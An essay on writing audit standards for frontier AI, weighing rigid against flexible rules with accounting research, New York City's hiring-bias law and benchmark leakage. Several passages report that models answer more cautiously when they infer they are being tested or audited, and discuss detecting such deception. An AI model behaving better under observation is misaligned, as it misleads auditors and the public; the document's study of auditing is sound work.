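# Rigid and flexible audit standards for frontier AI: how each fails and how to write one that holds

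## What an audit standard fixes and what it leaves to judgement

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI systems. Many of them publish a safety framework, a written policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks such as help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. People outside the company can read the policy but cannot see whether the company follows it. In an audit, an independent outside party uses non-public information to check this and states a conclusion that others can rely on.

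An audit standard is a set of rules covering what the auditor measures the developer against, how the auditor gathers evidence, who may conduct the audit, and what form the report takes. A rigid standard fixes in advance what the auditor must check and what counts as a pass. A flexible standard states an aim and leaves the checks and the verdict to judgement.

The choice is pressing in December 2026 because governments and companies have promised audits before anyone has settled the rules for them. An Illinois law will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028. Under the voluntary White House Accord, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, a month before their own minimum control standards fall due (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). California's governor has signed bills that set up a framework for outside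 assessors and a state registry of AI auditors, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. Yet Krywko found in September that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Some guidance exists, including a best-practice document for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government bodies. The developers may also write rules themselves. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) described reported plans for an industry body modelled on the one that polices American stockbrokers.

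### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that before releasing a model, it will test whether the model can give serious help with a cyberattack. If the model can, the developer will hold the release until safeguards are working. An auditor has to find out whether the developer kept this promise for a model it released in June.

The auditor starts with the criteria against which to measure the developer. These can come from a law, a published standard or, as in this case, the developer's own written policy. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, 2013), the main international rulebook for audits of things other than past financial results, requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The promise about cyberattacks doesn't meet these requirements because it leaves "serious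 help" undefined. One auditor might count a model that explains a known software flaw, while another might count only a model that can break into a defended network.

Different sensible criteria can produce different results. The IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one evaluator might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases. In the cyberattack case, the parties could agree that "serious help" means completing at least a fifth of a named set of hacking tasks. If they cannot agree on suitable criteria, the auditor should decline the audit, unless the law requires it, or audit only the part that has suitable criteria.

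The next question is scope, meaning which models, months and parts of the company the audit covers. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), warns that a developer rarely runs only one system. Besides its public product, it has research models, previews for business partners, and internal tools with wider permissions. An auditor can correctly report that one model is well controlled and still give readers a false picture of the company.

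The auditor then needs access, which may be limited to sending the model questions or may extend to the model's internal workings, test records, incident reports and staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that access to people matters most. He thinks an auditor given a million documents gets as little done as one given none.

Once the auditor has access, it carries out the procedures, meaning the work of gathering evidence. It might re-run a sample of the hacking tests, check that the tested model is the one the company released, read the sign-off record and interview whoever signed it. Auditors judge both the quantity and the quality of evidence, and AI makes quality hard to judge. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported in August 2026 that models behave differently depending on who they infer the user is,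 giving more cautious answers to AI company staff. The effects were small on average, but a model that detects an auditor may still behave better than it does with the public.

Last, the auditor reaches a conclusion and reports it. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state the scope, the auditor's level of confidence, the conclusions, the reasoning behind them and any recommendations. The board would get the full text, and the public would get a summary with a statement from the auditor that it is fair.

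### What the developer must achieve and how the auditor must work

A safety standard sets out what the developer must achieve. For instance, it might bar companies from releasing a model that can complete a fifth of those hacking tasks unless tested safeguards are in place. An audit standard covers how the auditor must work. It has to refer to criteria the auditor can measure against, and a safety standard is the obvious source for them.

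In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026), Shea Brown of the audit firm BABL AI argues that accountants worked out the rules for auditors decades ago, including those on independence, evidence and reporting. Brown thinks the AI field is spending effort on such rules when it lacks criteria for how AI systems should behave. An auditor can't audit the claim that a hiring tool is fair, but can check whether it selects people from different groups at similar rates, within a stated tolerance.

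Brown's firm sells this kind of work and lobbied for European rules based on the accountants' standard, so the argument is partly commercial. It is still mostly right about criteria. It goes a little too far on the auditor's own work because, as Brown notes, an AI system can answer the same question differently each time, and the existing rules don't indicate how many answers make a sufficient sample. A drafter can borrow the structure of an audit from accountancy but still has to work out how much testing is enough.

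Some published standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI management, set requirements for a company's policies, documents and lines of responsibility. A developer can meet all of these requirements while its model does something dangerous, because they don't cover the model's behaviour.

### How sure the auditor has to be

Assurance is the confidence an audit gives to the people who rely on it, and auditors offer it at two levels. In a reasonable assurance audit, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states a positive opinion, such as that the developer tested the June model as its policy requires. In a limited assurance audit, the auditor does less work and states the conclusion negatively, for example that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the developer broke its policy. Neither is a guarantee, because,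 as the accountants' institute ICAEW points out, the risk never falls to zero.

An invented example shows how the amount of audit work affects the risk of missing a breach. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a release broke the policy, and that the developer's own checks would catch and correct half of such cases. That leaves a 10% chance of an uncorrected breach. If the auditor's procedures would find 80% of those, the chance that a breach exists and the auditor misses it is 2%. If the auditor does less work and would find only 40%, the chance is 6%. Of these three factors, the auditor controls only the share of uncorrected breaches its procedures would find. Real auditors cannot quantify these risks so precisely, and the IAASB treats them as a matter of judgement.

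Limited assurance also covers a wide range, from barely more than a trivial amount of confidence to just short of reasonable assurance. Two auditors can therefore give the same conclusion after very different amounts of work, which is why the IAASB wants the report to include a summary of what the auditor did. The criteria must be just as clear at a lower level of assurance, so if "serious help" is too vague for a thorough audit, it is also too vague for a limited one.

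Brundage and colleagues propose their own four-step scale for AI. Their sample conclusion from the light end is that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Such an audit could miss abilities that take skill to draw out, models the company never disclosed, and anything else the company hid. They concede that in some other fields, work this light would not count as an audit.

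### Five places where a standard can be strict or loose

A standard can be rigid or flexible in at least five respects, and a drafter can decide each one separately, though people tend to describe a standard as rigid or flexible overall. The examples below are invented.

| | A strict rule | A loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The model must refuse 95% of a published list of dangerous requests | The developer must keep catastrophic risk acceptably low |
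| Procedures | The auditor must re-run 50 of the developer's safety tests | The auditor must do whatever work the conclusion needs |
| Who may audit | Only firms on a state register that earn under 10% of their fees from the developer | Any outside party with relevant expertise |
| Access | The auditor may interview any employee and test the model with its safeguards off | The developer must give "appropriate" access |
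| Form of report | Set headings, one of three permitted verdicts, publication within 30 days | A letter to the board in the auditor's own words |

Existing rules are strict on some points and flexible on others. New York City's law on automated hiring tools is strict on criteria, requiring an independent audit that measures one specific kind of bias. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil society group, argues that this approach is excellent for comparing companies but poor for spotting forms of discrimination nobody had thought of. The US standards agency NIST is flexible on procedures. Its outline for an AI testing standard avoids prescribing particular methods because they are changing so quickly.

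The IAASB combines firm rules with considerable freedom. An auditor must meet ethical and independence requirements, refuse jobs that lack suitable criteria, and put the conclusion in a written report. The IAASB leaves the choice, timing and extent of procedures to the auditor's professional judgement, on the ground that nobody writing a general standard can foresee every case. In exceptional circumstances, the auditor may replace a required procedure that would not work with another that achieves the same aim. Brundage and colleagues want a similar mixture for AI, with common steps and a common report structure but freedom for auditors to choose methods and widen the scope as they find problems.

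A strict rule can fail when a drafter copies it from another field. In other fields, an audit firm's independence is in doubt when one client supplies 10% or 15% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues suspect those limits are too low for frontier AI, where there are so few developers that a specialist auditor could hardly stay under them.

The settings also affect each other. A precise pass mark for dangerous requests does little good if the developer decides which version of the model the auditor may test. A standard can also be too rigid and too flexible at once, for example by fixing every test while letting the developer pick a friendly auditor.

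### The dilemma

Three kinds of failure come up repeatedly in arguments about audit standards, and the June release can illustrate all of them.

- **Box-ticking** is satisfying every listed check while the danger behind the list goes unexamined. The developer runs all the hacking tests its policy names, and nobody looks at the new tools that let the model act on outside computers.
- **Opinion shopping** is choosing the auditor, scope, criteria or timing most likely to give a favourable conclusion. The developer asks several firms how they would read "serious help" and hires the one with the most generous reading.
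- **Corner-cutting** is an auditor doing less work than its conclusion needs. The auditor reads the developer's summary of its test results, re-runs nothing, and signs anyway.

Brundage and colleagues argue that audits have to be rigorous enough to convince sceptics and adaptable enough to keep up with a very fast industry. Standards that are too rigid, they say, turn audits into box-ticking that misses the real risks, while standards that are too flexible let companies shop for favourable opinions and auditors cut corners.

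They give two reasons why the balance is hard to strike. One is Goodhart's law, the observation that once a measure becomes a target, people work on the measure and neglect the thing it stood for. If the pass mark is a published list of dangerous requests, a developer can train its model to refuse those requests and do nothing about the same requests in other words. The other is that AI changes over months, while standards usually take years to change. The IAASB, for example, published its revised text of the accountants' rulebook in December 2013, and it applied only to reports dated from December 2015. But that text is still usable for AI more than a decade later, largely because it never listed the tests an auditor should run.

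Both reasons count mainly against rigid standards. The case against flexible ones, which Brundage and colleagues make elsewhere in the paper, is about financial incentives. When companies choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor may fear that an unwelcome finding will lose it the next contract. That pressure exists under any standard, but it can influence an audit more easily under a flexible one, because a lenient auditor can always describe leniency as judgement.

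Loose wording can produce box-ticking too, so the split is less clear than it sounds. Bogen notes that "red teaming" can mean an open-ended search for unknown problems or a narrow test of one known weakness. A law that requires red teaming without stating its purpose lets a company do whichever is easier and report that it has complied. Lawmakers can fix this by making the purpose clearer, which need not mean listing more tests.

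Delay does not solve the problem either. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the same dilemma in AI policy generally: rules made early may entrench methods that do not work, while waiting leaves serious risks uncovered. Brundage and colleagues would write durable goals into the standard, let the detailed practices change as AI does, and create an oversight body that can inspect auditors and revoke their credentials. A drafter still has to decide whether each requirement belongs with the goals or the practices.

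## Deciding how precise a requirement should be

Lawmakers must decide how precise to be in almost every law they write. A speed limit of 60 miles an hour fixes what is legal before anyone drives, while a ban on driving "too fast for the conditions" leaves a court to decide afterwards. Lawyers call the first a rule and the second a standard. An audit standard usually contains both, so the terms "precise requirement" and "vague requirement" are clearer here.

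### When precision pays for itself

Kaplow (1992) argued in *Rules Versus Standards* that a precise requirement costs more to write, because the drafter has to settle its content in advance, while a vague one costs more to apply, because companies have to predict what it means and enforcers have to decide case by case. Precision can also improve compliance, because people who can easily find out what the law requires are more likely to act on it.

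The promise about cyberattacks leaves the phrase "serious help" undefined. Suppose a precise definition costs $2 million to write, because experts must build and check a set of hacking tasks, and $20,000 to apply in each audit. A vague definition costs $200,000 to write, but auditors then spend $80,000 per audit working out what it means. The precise definition costs $1.8 million more upfront and saves $60,000 per audit, so it pays for itself after 30 audits. With six developers each audited once a year, that takes five years. If the hacking tasks are out of date after one year, only six audits use them, and the precise definition costs $1.44 million more overall than the vague one.

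The result changes if the definition applies to every model release. Six developers with ten annual releases each would use it 60 times a year, and after six months it would have saved as much as it took to write. So a drafter should estimate how often people will apply a requirement before it becomes outdated, rather than count the companies it covers.

The cases a precise requirement covers also need to be alike. If they differ in ways the drafter did not foresee, the requirement will prohibit some harmless conduct and allow some harmful conduct. Kaplow separates this problem from the question of whether the law's content is set before or after people act. A speed limit, for example, can vary by road, weather and vehicle and still be precise. A drafter who finds one number too crude can therefore write several, though this takes more work, before relying on judgement.

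Kaplow was writing about law in general, where a court or an agency usually decides what a vague requirement means. In an audit, the auditor decides first, so vague wording also creates the risk of a lenient reading. The calculations above don't include that risk.

### Toughness and vagueness

*The Economics of Setting Auditing Standards* (Ye and Simunic, 2012) treats a standard's toughness and its vagueness as separate properties. "The auditor must re-run one safety test" is precise but very lax, while "The auditor must do everything a highly skilled team could reasonably do" is vague but tough.

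A simple model with invented numbers shows how the two interact. Each hour of work costs the auditor $300. If the auditor misses a breach that later comes to light, an inspector decides whether the auditor did enough work and imposes a penalty if not. The auditor estimates that doing too little work carries a 5% chance of a $10 million penalty, an expected cost of $500,000.

If the standard requires exactly 1,000 hours, complying costs $300,000. That is less than the expected penalty, so the auditor does 1,000 hours and stops. Now suppose the standard requires "sufficient work", and inspectors' readings of that phrase are spread evenly between 800 and 1,200 hours. Within that range, each extra hour costs $300 but cuts the expected penalty by $1,250, so the auditor works the full 1,200 hours, 200 more than under the exact standard.

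A very vague requirement has the opposite effect. If inspectors' interpretations of it range from 200 to 1,800 hours of work, an auditor must spend $540,000 to be sure of satisfying the strictest inspector, which is more than the expected penalty. Doing almost nothing and risking the penalty is then cheaper.

The value of the extra 200 hours in the middle case depends on how strict the standard was to begin with. If the job needs 1,000 hours, the extra hours waste $60,000. If it needs 1,200 and the drafter wrote 1,000, by mistake or because of lobbying, the vagueness happens to correct the error. A drafter who knew the right number could write it down, so vagueness is most useful when nobody knows the right number, or when it differs so much between developers that any single figure would be too high for some and too low for others.

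A range also needs a larger penalty than a precise requirement does. If the expected penalty falls to $320,000, the precise requirement of 1,000 hours still works, because complying costs $300,000. The range of 800 to 1,200 hours no longer works, because being sure of complying takes 1,200 hours, which costs $360,000.

Schantl and Wagenhofer (2021), in *Principles Based versus Rules Based Accounting Standards*, model company accounts and find that principles do better than rules when penalties are high, though imperfect enforcement reduces the advantage. A mixture of the two is best when the enforcer's information is coarse. How tough a standard should be can also depend on the courts. Simunic, Ye and Zhang, in *The Economics of Setting Auditing Standards under Different Legal Regimes*, derive different levels of toughness for legal systems that differ in how uncertain the outcome of a case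 is, among other things. A drafter should therefore be wary of copying a standard from a country where auditors face different legal risks.

The audit-hours model assumes that the auditor cares only about money, knows how widely inspectors disagree, and faces the same penalty for falling ten hours short as for falling a thousand short. It also treats hours as a measure of quality, which they are not. Because of these simplifications, I trust the direction of its results more than their size.

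### What happened when researchers varied the wording

Most of the evidence comes from accounting and tax, where researchers can give professionals the same case under differently worded standards. *Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards* (Nelson, 2002) reviews this work and includes a survey Nelson ran with two colleagues. In the survey, 253 auditors described 515 attempts by clients to skew their accounts towards a result they wanted. The table shows the share of these attempts that auditors required the client to correct.

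| | Client relied on a judgement or estimate | Client redesigned the deal itself |
|---|---|---|
| Vague accounting standard | 115 of 292 (39%) | 7 of 21 (33%) |
| Precise accounting standard | 97 of 156 (62%) | 7 of 46 (15%) |

Precise wording helped auditors a great deal when the client was only arguing, because the auditors could point to the rule, but it hindered them when the client had arranged the deal to fit the rule. For example, American accounting rules once required a company to record a lease much like a purchase if it ran for 75% or more of the property's useful life. A company that wanted to keep the debt off its books could sign a lease for 74%. Auditors in the survey were usually reluctant to object that such a deal broke the spirit of the rule, even when the rule included a warning that its criteria did not fit every case.

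These figures suggest that precision would stop helping if clients redesigned the deal in about half of their attempts under precise standards. Auditors would then correct about 39% of all attempts, the same share as under vague standards. In the survey, clients redesigned the deal in 23% of their attempts under precise standards. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 67 redesigned deals and on attempts that auditors noticed and remembered. The survey also cannot count the attempts that a precise rule discouraged altogether.

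Experiments on auditors mostly agree with the left-hand column. Nelson describes one in which Trompeter gave audit partners three cases. The partners were more likely to allow a client's profit-raising treatment when the accounting standard was less precise. *Effects of authoritative guidance availability and audit committee effectiveness on auditors' judgments* (Ng and Tan, 2003) tested a negotiation over a correction that would affect whether the client met analysts' profit forecasts. The experiment varied whether official guidance existed on the point and whether the client had an effective audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the audit. Guidance made more difference to the outcome auditors expected when the committee was ineffective, so auditors need a clear text more when they have nobody on the board to turn to.

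Precise wording constrains people less when the evidence is open to interpretation. In *The Ability of Professional Standards to Mitigate Aggressive Reporting*, Cuccia, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1995) ran two experiments in which tax practitioners worked under either a vague verbal threshold or a stricter numerical one. Practitioners given the verbal threshold interpreted its wording generously to support the position that suited the client. Those given the numerical threshold interpreted the evidence generously instead, and their decisions were just as aggressive.

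In the experiments that support vague wording, company managers decide how to apply the standard. *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two experiments in which chief financial officers classified a lease. Those working under the less precise standard were less likely to report aggressively. They also agreed with each other more, which counts against the argument that precise rules produce consistency.

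Hunter, Rose and colleagues, in *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, extended that study with 135 experienced preparers of accounts, over half of them chief financial officers. They varied both the precision of the standard and whether the manager was rewarded for short-term or long-term results. The precise standard led to more profit-raising choices when the rewards were short-term, as in the earlier study, but to fewer when they were long-term.

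### Why the findings point different ways

Much of the disagreement comes from who is making the decision. An auditor can use a precise rule to refuse a client, while a manager can use the same rule to defend a choice to the auditor. Agoglia and colleagues expected managers under a vague standard to worry about justifying themselves to regulators, and what participants said afterwards supported this. Managers who have complied with a precise rule have less reason to worry about that.

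The two findings on audit committees can be reconciled, because in both cases the committee mattered most where the other restraint was weak. Ng and Tan's result implies that a strong committee matters more to auditors when guidance is missing, since they then have no text to rely on. Agoglia and colleagues found that a strong committee restrained managers only when the standard was precise, which let them use its wording to justify their choices.

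Nelson concludes that people tend to report in line with their incentives whether the standard is precise or vague, and recommends vague wording with vigorous enforcement. The model with the inspector supports the same approach. Most of the experiments on auditors gave them reasons to please the client, but in a study by Hackenbrack and Nelson, auditors read a vague requirement more conservatively when the client exposed them to a higher risk of lawsuits and reputational damage.

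Numbers are not always clearer than words. Audit managers disagree about what "probable" means, but studies of auditors' risk judgements conflict on whether numerical probabilities produce more agreement. A threshold such as 75% of a property's useful life works well because an accountant can calculate the figure to compare with it. Adding rules can also make a standard so complicated that people miss parts of it, though Nelson notes that an index or a fixed order of steps can make a long standard easier to use.

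None of these participants was auditing an AI developer. The findings about arguing and redesigning seem most likely to apply to AI audits, because a developer can do both. If the limit is 20% of a set of hacking tasks, the developer can dispute whether the model completed a task, or adjust the model until it completes 19%.

### Four tests for a single requirement

**How fast is the subject changing?** METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, tracks the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the original trend, a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27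 hours.

Formal standards change much more slowly. The IAASB's revised rulebook took effect two years after it was published. The American and international accounting boards issued a joint revenue standard in May 2014, and in August 2015 the American board postponed its start by a year. The American lease standard dated from 1976 and was not fully replaced until 2016.

If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about a hundredfold in two years, compared with about elevenfold at the older pace. Even if drafters revised a standard every year, task length would grow about tenfold between versions at the faster pace. A pass mark tied to what models can do will therefore usually be out of date before it applies. Many things an auditor checks, such as who signed a release form, have little to do with this trend, so a drafter can safely set precise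 requirements for them.

**Can anyone measure the harm?** If not, the drafter has to measure a stand-in for it, and should ask how easily a developer could game that measure. The measurement also has to be accurate enough to show whether a model is over the limit. When METR estimated how long a task Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could handle, the upper end of its range was 2.3 times its best estimate, and METR had measured human working times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. Suppose a requirement applied to any model that could handle ten-hour tasks. A model with a best estimate of five hours and the same spread might be able to handle tasks of eleven and a half hours, so an auditor could not say with confidence whether the requirement applied.

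Kaplow's test for how precise to make a requirement is how many times people will apply it. The count should include only decisions made before the next revision. Writing a precise requirement is worth the work for hundreds of similar decisions, but seldom for three unusual ones.

A drafter can test whether an auditor could prove a breach by writing the sentence that would report it, then listing the documents or test results that would support that sentence. If the list is empty, tougher wording will not help, but the drafter can instead require conduct that leaves a record. Clear requirements also help auditors in disputes with management. In an experiment by Knapp that Nelson describes, audit committee members were less likely to support the auditor against management when the relevant rule was a matter of judgement.

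The tests can give different answers for different parts of one requirement, which is a sign that the drafter should split it.

### Securing model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Suppose a first draft reads, "The developer must keep its model weights secure."

Theft is a poor measure of security because a thief may leave no trace, and a company that has not been robbed may only have been lucky. Access is much easier to check because a log can prove a breach. Basic controls, such as logging requests and requiring two people to approve each one, change more slowly than the models they protect. There may be only six developers, but each could handle thousands of similar access requests a year.

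This part of the requirement should be precise: "Two named people must approve each grant of access to the weights, and the log must record both approvals." The auditor can then check a random sample of grants. If 5% of grants lacked an approval, a sample of 60 would include at least one such grant about 95% of the time.

The developer could still get around the wording, for instance by keeping a compressed copy of the model and not calling it "weights". The definition should cover any file from which someone could rebuild a working model, and give a few examples. Nelson likewise suggests relying more on examples than on bright lines where companies are likely to structure deals to avoid a rule.

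Requirements for protection against attackers need vaguer wording, because attackers change their methods and look for whatever a fixed list of safeguards leaves out. The standard could require safeguards that would stop a well-resourced criminal group, and have the auditor commission a team to try to break in. This test would be compulsory, but the auditor would judge the result.

### Detecting deceptive behaviour

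A model behaves deceptively when it gives people a false impression, for example by acting more cautiously when it infers that someone is testing it. A drafter who wants a firm rule might write, "No more than 1% of the model's answers may be deceptive."

This fails all four tests. Models and the methods for testing them are changing quickly, and there is no agreed measure of deception. Each new model may mislead people in a different way, so there are few similar cases. A breach would be hard to prove because a false answer may be an honest mistake. Cuccia and colleagues' experiments suggest that a developer over the limit would reclassify some deceptive answers as mistakes. If its reviewers had flagged 14 of 1,000 answers as deceptive, reclassifying five would lower the rate from 1.4% to 0.9%, and the model would pass.

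The standard should specify precisely how to search for deception, but let the auditor judge whether the evidence supports what the developer says about deception. It could require the developer to keep the results of every test, including abandoned ones, and to give a written reason for each flagged answer it dismisses. It could also let the auditor test the version the public will use, with tests the developer has not seen. An auditor can prove a breach of any of these requirements.

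The duty to make that judgement is vague and works only when a careless auditor has something to lose. Frontier AI auditing has no established inspector yet, and until it does, the standard should also require a minimum amount of testing that the auditor designs. In the model of audit hours, a floor of 1,000 hours would keep the auditor from doing almost nothing when the duty to do more was too vague to enforce.

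## How fixed checklists become box-ticking, and how to recognise it

A checklist usually turns into box-ticking gradually, without anyone setting out to cheat. Suppose an audit standard requires a model to pass 40 hacking tests before release. The experts who wrote the list covered most of the dangers they knew about, so the board, the regulator and the press come to treat a pass as proof that the model is safe.

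A failed test now delays a release, so managers put their best people on the 40 tests. They reassign the engineer who was studying what the model can do with outside computers, because no test covers that. A year later, the next model also passes all 40 tests, but by then the result shows mainly that the company prepared for them.

### Why effort follows the list

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 paper on monetary policy by Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England. He warned that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it to control something. The Bank had found a fairly stable link between the money supply and interest rates, but the link broke down in the early 1970s as policy came to depend on it. People later applied the law to many other measures, such as exam results and hospital waiting times.

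The distortion tends to be worst near a pass mark. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) cites research on school exams and on scientists who adjust their analysis until a result counts as statistically significant. A model that scores just under the limit therefore deserves a closer look than one that scores far below it.

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain why effort shifts to measured tasks even when everyone is honest. In their model, a worker has several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. An hour of work takes the same effort on any task. If the employer pays a bonus for the measured tasks, the worker spends every hour on them because time on the others earns nothing extra. When the unmeasured tasks matter enough, the employer does better to pay a flat wage, provided people will do some work without a bonus.

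An invented example shows how many dangers a safety team can miss by working only from a checklist. A model has 40 dangers, 20 of them on the list. The team has 100 working days, and every 20 days spent on either the listed or the unlisted dangers halves the number still undiscovered in that group. If the team divides its time equally, it finds about 33 of the 40. If it spends all its time on the list, it finds about 19, but the company's record looks better because the share of listed dangers found rises from 82% to 97%.

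The result depends on the tasks competing for time. If running the listed tests also turns up unlisted dangers, rewarding people for running them helps with both tasks. Holmström and Milgrom also show that an employer can gain by giving easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. An audit standard could do this by requiring a separate team to search for unlisted dangers, and by not judging that team on the pass rate.

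### How a pass loses its meaning

Even if effort stayed constant, the list would become outdated. In another invented example, experts publish a list that covers 90% of the important ways a model can fail. Each month the list loses 5% of its remaining coverage, because models gain new abilities and the tests become familiar. After *n* months, its coverage is 90% × 0.95ⁿ.

Suppose also that one model in ten starts with a single serious flaw, which is equally likely to be any of the important failures. Developers find and fix every listed flaw before the auditor arrives, so every model passes.

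| Months since publication | Failures the list covers | Models that pass | Passing models with a serious flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 100% | 1.0% |
| 12 | 49% | 100% | 5.1% |
| 24 | 26% | 100% | 7.4% |
| 36 | 14% | 100% | 8.6% |

At first, the list cuts the chance of a serious flaw from 10% to 1%, but after three years it cuts it only to 8.6%. Nobody could detect this from the audit results, because they are the same every year. Someone has to look for failures by means other than the list and work out how many of them the list would have caught.

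Restoring the list's coverage to 90% once a year would still let it fall to 49% before each revision. Keeping it above 80% would take a revision about every ten weeks. The 5% rate is an assumption, and a list of basic security controls would go out of date much more slowly.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is an unusually well-documented AI audit rule, and it is rigid in some places and loose in others. Employers who use software to score or screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor check it each year for bias by race and sex, publish a summary of the audit, and tell candidates about the software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law in July 2023.

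The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its members that the tool selects, and divides it by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.8. Federal regulators have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

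For tools that give scores, the auditor must compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers set their own cut-offs, which may be much higher. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of them are men, the women's actual ratio is 0.25. An auditor who follows the formula correctly will miss this disparity.

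The list of groups had a similar effect. Nearly every audit that Gerchick and colleagues reviewed covered only the race and sex categories the law requires, although age and disability are also long-standing grounds for discrimination in hiring.

Missing information weakened the results further. In 83% of the audits, some candidates had not given their race or sex. The law requires auditors to report how many such candidates there were, but not to work out how they might change the result. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose another 50 candidates did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the women's ratio would be 0.53 if the tool rejected them all and 1.2 if it selected them all. Gerchick and colleagues did this kind of calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure assumes that all the missing candidates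 belong to one group, which they call unlikely. When they spread those candidates across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

Auditors had more freedom in choosing data. When an employer has too few real candidates, the auditor may use "test data", which means anything other than hiring records. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used randomly generated scores. Random scores don't depend on a candidate's sex, so such an audit will usually look fair even if the real tool is biased.

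Each employer judges for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders cannot see how it decided. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law covers an employer that gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each. If the employer lowers the score's weight to 30% and raises each interview's to 35%, it can use the same software without an audit.

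In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for information from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, since some may have used no such software and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Researchers can therefore count the employers who visibly complied but cannot tell how many broke the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

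Employers also had a reason to hide bad results, because a low ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination. Several auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

Wright and colleagues collected 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues examined 116 audits published by November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. These findings are compatible because each report in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they occur at random, about half of reports that long will contain at least one. The small share of low ratios in the earlier study therefore does not mean that nearly every tool was free of them.

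The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city found one problem in audits from 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The city relied mainly on complaints, yet 75% of the comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the department.

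Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full. Citing limited resources, it declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The department received so few complaints that it was in a poor position to judge how common violations were. Timko and Schmidt's firm performs these bias audits, so it has a commercial interest in the law. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a new commissioner, more money and more staff.

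Because the rules were rigid, auditors could follow the formula and miss bias at an employer's real cut-off. The rules were also loose in places, which let employers leave themselves out and let random scores count as data. Enforcement was poor for a separate reason, which was that the department did not use its workbook for investigations.

These faults need different remedies. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a covered tool. This would make missing audits easier to find only if employers also had to declare the tools they believe the law does not cover.

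### When test questions leak into training

An AI model can learn the answers to a published test during training, even if nobody intends it to. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that OpenAI released in August 2024, became a standard measure of coding ability. Each problem came from a real fault in public software, and the model had to write a fix that passed hidden tests. Three experts had reviewed each problem.

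In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how researchers asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to recall the benchmark's problems. For some problems, every model could reproduce either the original human fix or specific details of the problem's wording. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the researchers considered almost impossible, and while working on one of them, it recalled details from the software's release notes.

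Many of the tests were also faulty. OpenAI examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct answers for not using a particular function name that the model had never been told to use. The faulty problems made up at least 16% of the full set, above the 5–10% error rate that the research group Epoch AI had estimated.

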